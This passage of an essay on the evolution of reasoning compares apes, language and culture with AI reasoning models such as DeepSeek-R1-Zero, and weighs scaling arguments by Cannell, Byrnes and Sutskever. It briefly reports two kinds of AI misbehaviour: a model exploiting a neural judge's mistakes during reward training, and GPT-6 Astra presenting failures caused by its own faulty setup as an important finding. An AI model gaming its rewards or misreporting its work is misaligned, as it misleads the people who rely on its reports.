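In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who communicated with gestures they had largely invented themselves. These adults had jobs and handled money, but when they tried to match the number of objects in a set or show it with their fingers, they were often slightly wrong if there were more than three. Hearing adults without schooling did not have this trouble. A list of number words seems to help people keep exact quantities in mind, which they must do in any long calculation.

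In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested users of a new Nicaraguan sign language. The first signers, who had few signs for thinking and knowing, were worse than younger signers at predicting what somebody with a mistaken belief would do. Over the next two years they learned more of these signs, and their predictions improved. They were already adults, so brain growth could not have caused the improvement.

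Deafness itself does not cause such problems. Matthew Hall and colleagues reported in 2017 that deaf children who had signed with their parents from birth had no more trouble with planning and self-control than hearing children, according to parents' ratings. Studies have often found more trouble in deaf children who learned language late.

The Nicaraguan studies involved few people, and people who lack language usually also miss much of the teaching and company that come with it. Adults without a conventional language can still hold a job and manage their affairs. Language seems to extend deliberate reasoning greatly, but people are capable of some without it.

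### Apes in human homes

If culture alone were enough to produce deliberate reasoning, an ape raised in a human family should learn to reason like a person. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her with their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken requests but never spoke. Keith and Catherine Hayes later raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home for several years but taught her to say only about four words.

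A human upbringing changes apes. Leavens and colleagues report that virtually every home-raised or language-trained ape points at things to inform people about them, which some psychologists had thought only humans do. Gua, a home-raised chimpanzee, pointed to her nose when somebody asked where it was. But no home-raised ape has learned long multiplication or how to follow an extended argument, both of which ordinary children routinely learn.

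Apes and children must therefore differ in something they inherit, but these cases don't show what it is. Apes could have too little memory, little interest in copying people or, for speech, poor control of the voice. The cases also involve few animals, and no ape has had the years of schooling that most children get.

### How small the inherited difference could be

A modest improvement in learning from others can have a large effect once knowledge accumulates. Suppose a group invents one useful technique per generation, and each older technique has a probability *r* of surviving into the next. The number of techniques then settles at about 1/(1 − *r*), which is two if half survive each generation, ten if 90% survive, and 100 if 99% survive.

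Nobody has measured such rates in our ancestors, and inventions do not arrive one per generation. But the calculation shows how a small difference between two species in how well their members learn from one another could lead to a very large difference in what they know. The growth would also be quick by evolutionary standards. If 99% of techniques survived each generation, a group that started with none would have 90 after about 230 generations, or less than 6,000 years.

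A larger brain could have raised the survival rate by letting learners remember longer procedures. A longer childhood or a stronger urge to copy could also have raised it. None of these changes requires a new organ. Culture would then have made the same brain more effective, because a numeral or a word for a relation leaves more working memory free for the next step.

Culture may also have driven the growth of the brain. Henrich thinks the human brain tripled in size because people needed to learn and store ever more cultural knowledge. Individuals with larger brains could learn more, which left more for the next generation to learn and gave larger brains a further advantage. Stone tools came before most of the growth in brain size, as this account requires. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* compares Henrich's account with an older theory that has a similar feedback, in which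 people needed larger brains to outwit each other.

Orangutans provide a small test of whether social learning favours general ability. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, with Bornean ones, which are more solitary. The Sumatran orangutans solved problems better and showed more restraint, although both groups lived in similar conditions. The two species also differ in other ways, so a single comparison cannot prove that sociability was the cause. If Henrich is right about humans, what our ancestors had already learned from each other partly caused the growth in brain size that the short-time argument treats as the source of reasoning.

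## What AI systems add to the argument

People usually make the short-time argument to settle a dispute about AI, but AI systems also allow an experiment that nobody can run on apes. Engineers can take a network that gives quick, automatic answers, change one thing about how they use or train it, and see whether it starts to reason in steps. The results show one way that something like System 2 can arise from something like System 1. Using ape brains to predict the abilities of larger AI systems requires premises that can't come from biology.

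### Writing out the steps

A language model is a large artificial neural network that predicts the next word in a text. During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next word. It adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the right word slightly more likely. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

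The network does roughly the same amount of calculation for every word. If it has to answer 17 × 24 immediately, it must do the whole multiplication while producing the start of the answer. If it first writes out the partial products, as a person might in inner speech, it can spread the work over many words and reread the intermediate results as it goes. The text then does part of what working memory does for a person.

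In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured how much writing out the working helps a language model. They gave school word problems, with eight examples to follow, to PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples showed only questions and answers, and 57% when they also showed the working. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised another model's score on an arithmetic test from 18% to 79%. Neither team changed any parameters, so the gains from this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, came entirely from using existing models differently.

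Writing out their working helped only large models. Wei and colleagues found that the benefit appeared at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and sometimes did worse than when they answered directly. But scaling alone had not made the models write out their working.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A prompt can only call up ways of reasoning that a model has already learned from its training text. Developers next began to reward models for correct answers, a form of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1, an early model trained this way, in September 2024 but published few details. The cleanest published case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

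DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the model, explains that the rewards followed simple rules. A program checked whether the final answer was right or the code ran correctly, and whether the model had put its thinking in the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as a judge because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

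For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. Suppose it wrote 16 and four were correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the words in the correct answers more likely, because those answers scored 0.75 above the average, and the words in the wrong answers less likely, because those answers scored 0.25 below it. The rewards do not identify which steps were good. If all 16 answers are wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem.

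*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) traces how the DeepSeek team developed its method and gives most of the scores below. These scores are on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

| Model | Training after next-word prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards only | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, most common of 64 answers | Rewards only | 86.7% |
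| DeepSeek-R1 | Worked examples and rewards | 79.8% |
| 32-billion-parameter model | Rewards only | 47.0% |
| 32-billion-parameter model | Solutions written by a stronger model | 72.6% |

As the scores rose, the answers grew longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model also began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". The model's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added worked examples when it trained the final version, R1. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), encouraging the model to use one language lowered its performance. Apparently, the steps that work best for the model are not quite the ones people find easiest to follow.

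The last two rows of the table are relevant to the role of culture. The smaller model learned much more from a stronger model's solutions than from its own trial and error, and it ended up level with R1-Zero, which has about 20 times as many parameters in total. That ratio overstates the difference in size, because R1-Zero uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one word. Still, good teaching made up for the smaller model's disadvantage in size, and it seems to help people in a similar way.

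### A new ability, or an old one made reliable?

Before concluding that rewards created System 2 in a machine, we need to know what the base model could already do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek-V3-Base sometimes stopped to reconsider its answers before any reinforcement learning. It had presumably learned this from people's writing, which contains many corrections and second thoughts. They also found that the training formula penalised long wrong answers too lightly. Answers grew longer partly for this reason, so their length is not a sure sign of more careful thought.

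Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with reward-trained models by giving both many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. The reward-trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many. On this evidence, the rewards made solutions the base models could already produce more likely, without adding new ones.

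A model given many attempts may also get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand and included programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later reached a similar but milder conclusion. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Without that training, the model still solved every problem at least once in 64 attempts. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to stop, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they interpreted as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

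The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which trained a model with four billion parameters on a family of programming puzzles it had never fully solved in 128 attempts. Rewarding only full solutions would have taught the model nothing, since every attempt would have scored zero. It was instead trained in stages, first getting credit for programs that passed some of the tests, and went on to solve all 100 puzzles in a separate test set. The model could have had a success rate below one in several thousand at the start without anyone noticing, but it is hard to say it already had an ability that rare.

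Reinforcement learning can therefore do both, and much of its effect in the early models was to make them more reliable. Reliability matters most in long problems, where errors accumulate. A primate that found a three-step plan once in 50 tries would look to an observer like one that could not plan at all. If something in human evolution or upbringing raised that rate, it could have produced a difference as striking as the one between R1-Zero and its base model.

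### What models could do by late 2026

Models that reason in written steps have since gone far beyond school competitions. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI released a solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof by working with Anthropic's model, Claude.

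The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed a day later that it is correct and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had guided Claude over several months, whereas most of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October needed only a single prompt.

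The same generation of models falls short at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by the standard it would apply to an employee's work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none had met that standard on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

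That result slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the previous round, that they removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. On the remaining tasks, the two leading models of that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, when a careful employee would have suspected the setup.

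One likely reason for the contrast is that a program can check a proof but not a judgement about what matters. A checker lets developers give accurate rewards in training, and it catches errors before they spoil a long chain of steps. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, which fits this explanation. The contrast also shows that a system can get very good at working through steps without acquiring the rest of human competence, so even a complete account of System 2 would not explain everything that separates people from apes.

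### Was this just scaling?

R1-Zero had the same number of parameters as the model it started from but scored more than four times as high. DeepSeek had changed the goal of training from predicting the next word of a text to getting the answer right. A new training method is AI's counterpart to a new learning rule in the brain, so R1-Zero is poor evidence that scaling is enough.

But animals were learning from reward long before there were apes, and Lind uses this kind of learning to explain how apes come to value a tool. If something similar happened in our ancestors, they may have applied this old way of learning to something new, their own sequences of inner steps. That would have required some way of keeping the steps in mind, but not a new learning rule.

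Developers gave models a scratchpad and reinforced good chains of thought. The commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's site, called these additions "kind of trivial hacks" and took them as a sign that System 2 had never needed a revolutionary idea. The commenter would not be surprised if AGI were "some single-digit number" of such additions away, but would be surprised if it required something other than deep learning.

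Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, lists the same method among six "landmark discoveries". He and the commenter disagree less than it seems, because the change is easy to describe but had a large effect, as a few bits of new brain design could have. Calling it "trivial" is still misleading, because more than two years passed between Wei's demonstration and o1. An idea that looks obvious afterwards can take skilled people a long time to make work. Evolution has no foresight, so the fact that we can easily describe a change is little evidence that mutation and selection would produce it soon.

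The essay also makes scaling and new paradigms seem less opposed. In Alexander's account, new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue after more computation stopped improving the results of an older method. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, and then a return to the old pace. Reward training fits this pattern because it gave developers a new way to use computation, by having models write longer answers and practice more. But the pattern is based on only a few cases, and a suitable idea may not be ready next time.

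Model designs have also kept changing as models grow. The newsletter Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and calls the model "lightly looped". A looped network usually sends its signals through some of the same layers more than once before it produces a word. If the phrase means that here, the score reflects a change in the circuit plan as well as in size.

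### A primate brain plus language

Several people have used human evolution to predict how far language models will go. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, takes the most confident scaling view. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a standard primate brain with more neurons and a longer childhood.
2. A general-purpose learner gains new abilities as it grows, without anyone having to design them.
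3. Language gave human brains the knowledge of everyone who came before, instead of one lifetime's experience.
4. Artificial networks are also general-purpose learners, and they train on the same accumulated knowledge.

He concludes that scaling up such networks should produce human-level intelligence, as enlarging the primate brain did. He thinks a human raised by animals would be just a clever animal.

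The neuron counts support Cannell's first premise, but the evidence from genes and cells is less clear. Human neurons have more synapses and mature more slowly than those of chimpanzees, and nobody has compared the two species' learning rules. Cannell could call all these changes adjustments to settings, such as a network's size or learning rate, which engineers choose before training starts. That makes his premise hard to refute, because people can disagree about whether a change adjusts a setting or creates a new learning rule. He has had to consider at least one surprising result, from 2013, when Han and colleagues put human glial cells into young mice and the mice then learned several tasks faster. Human cells can evidently improve learning without a larger brain, but the experiment compared human cells with mouse cells, so the change may be much older than the human lineage.

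Language also explains less than he suggests, since deaf adults without a conventional language still managed their own affairs, and apes raised in human homes learned only a little of the language around them.

The fourth premise matters most for AI, and the mathematical results have made it more believable than it was when Cannell wrote about GPT-4. He thought GPT-4 lacked parts that intelligent brains use to plan and search, so he believed networks needed a few additions as well as scaling. Reward training arguably became one of those additions.

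### A simple core

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, accepts much of the same biology but reaches the opposite conclusion about language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he treats the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated throughout. He argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple because its design fits into a small genome, and adds that little evolution separates chimpanzees from humans. Yet the same brain invented farming, science and computers. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", and he thinks language models lack it.

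If Byrnes is right, we can't infer anything about scaling up language models from a scaled-up ape brain, because apes already had the core algorithm. Making a language model larger would be like enlarging a brain that runs the wrong algorithm. He expects someone to find the right one eventually, perhaps in 5 to 25 years, and expects that it will be able to learn to think at a human level on something like a single gaming graphics chip.

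The genome limits how much information about the brain's design can be inherited. Its three billion DNA letters, at two bits each, come to 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. But the code that defines a language model's network is also short, so we can't infer from the genome's small size whether the brain's algorithm and the model's are alike. Our closeness to chimpanzees suggests that the core of the brain's algorithm is older than the human lineage, but it isn't evidence about whether a language model has that core too. Byrnes's conclusion depends on his belief that language models will never get there, but he says he won't argue for that belief in the essay.

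Better evidence comes from how much language each kind of learner needs. Children hear at most about 100 million words by around age 13, whereas DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion words and parts of words, more than 100,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and act, and they inherit whatever evolution built into their brains, so comparing word counts alone isn't fair. But a gap that large makes it unlikely that children and language models learn in the same way.

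Recent results count partly against Byrnes. He had used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, to illustrate that people can take a long time to find a simple answer. Language models have since helped to prove it, and the first proof is enormous, though a shorter one may exist. His main test was whether AI could carry out a long project, such as founding a large company, without people assigning tasks and keeping it on course. Alpöge's months of guidance fit his description of AI that needs such help, but OpenAI's single-prompt results fit it much less well. For open-ended work, Epoch AI's findings do not yet contradict his claim.

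Cannell and Byrnes agree that apes had most of what human intelligence needed, but they disagree about whether artificial networks have it too. Evidence from fossils, genes or neuron counts cannot settle that disagreement.

### Sutskever's graph

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that training ever larger models on more text would end because there is only one internet. He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales. Most mammals lie along one line, while hominids, by which he meant humans and their extinct relatives, lie along a steeper one. He took this as a precedent for finding a different way to scale.

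The slope of such a line is the exponent b in the formula brain mass = a × body massᵇ. Across mammals it is roughly 0.75. *Australopithecus afarensis* weighed about 40 kilograms and had a brain of 446 millilitres, and people today weigh about 60 kilograms and have brains of 1,330 millilitres. The brain tripled while the body grew by half, which gives an exponent of about 2.7. With an exponent of 0.75, the brain would have reached only about 600 millilitres.

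The steeper line is real, and it agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding that the human brain is far larger than expected for a primate of our weight. But it describes brain size relative to body size, which has no obvious counterpart in AI because a language model has no body. In AI terms, our ancestors' brains became bigger networks, and the graph cannot show whether they also got more ability from each neuron. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts suggest that the extra tissue followed the ordinary primate rule, so the graph fits a larger ape brain at least as well as a new kind of brain.

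A better version of Sutskever's comparison comes from a 2020 study, cited by Byrnes, in which two designs of language network, the transformer and the older LSTM, improved along different curves as they grew. To show the same in brains, researchers would have to plot ability against neuron number for hominins and for other primates, and find that hominins gained more from each additional neuron. Nobody can test an extinct hominin's reasoning, so for now Sutskever's graph illustrates a hope about AI.

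### From ape brains to networks

If every premise of the short-time argument is true, and only size and culture separate our thinking from an ape's, then a larger ape-like brain raised among people can reason as humans do. Whether a language model can is a separate question. Even if ability climbs steeply as ape-like brains grow from chimpanzee to human size, we cannot infer the shape of the corresponding curve for artificial networks, or where today's models lie on it.

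The two curves correspond only loosely. People have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion, yet Marcus could still write essays about the larger model's many mistakes. If models behaved like ape brains on the verge of reasoning, a threefold increase in parameters should have been enough to make them reason.

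Another difference is that our ancestors had bodies, senses and goals long before anyone wrote down an argument, whereas a language model starts with text written by people who could already reason. A brain also keeps changing with experience, while a released model's parameters usually stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models improved by repeatedly playing a complex board game, although newer models have come out since. Models also do not divide neatly into two systems. The commenter noticed that, without a scratchpad, they can solve long problems that a person could solve only by deliberating.

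Networks that learn to recognise images develop edge detectors much like those in the visual cortex, which is some evidence that successful learners end up with similar solutions. If all of them did, findings about AI systems would be better evidence about human brains. But the first stage of vision is very different from deliberate reasoning, and language models need far more text than children do, which suggests that the two learn differently.

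The disanalogy also limits what critics of scaling can claim. If biologists discovered that humans have a learning rule that chimpanzees lack, it would not follow that language models need an equivalent. The models might already have one, or reach the same result in another way. The short-time argument depends on how little time evolution had, but engineers do not face that limit and can change a training method in an afternoon.

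The AI experiments bear more directly on evolution than evolution does on AI. They show that a system built to learn patterns can reason in steps, and that a small change can be enough to produce such reasoning once the system is large. They don't show whether this could happen without examples to learn from. Researchers could test this by removing worked solutions, arguments and self-corrections from a model's training text and then rewarding the model for correct answers. If it still began to break problems into steps, the result would be a much closer parallel to the first hominins who reasoned, who had nobody to copy. If it never did, that would suggest R1-Zero's reasoning depended more on human examples than on its own discovery.

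### Predicting sudden jumps

Some people predict that AI will improve abruptly because humans have achieved enormously more than chimpanzees, though the two separated recently. They expect a similar leap once AI crosses some threshold. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, objects that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. For most of evolution, whatever an animal learned was lost when it died, and only genes passed information on. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, so even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would advance some 100,000 times as fast as genes. Developers don't discard a model's learning after each small change to its design, so there is no comparable loss for AI to overcome. The figures are guesses, but if culture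 caused the human leap, that leap is no evidence that a slightly better network will suddenly become far more capable. Models that forget what they worked out in one session do lose some learning in a similar way, and fixing this could speed up progress, though developers can already feed good results back into training. Pope himself thinks rapid progress is possible for reasons specific to AI, such as models doing AI research or gathering their own training data, and people can study both directly without reference to apes.
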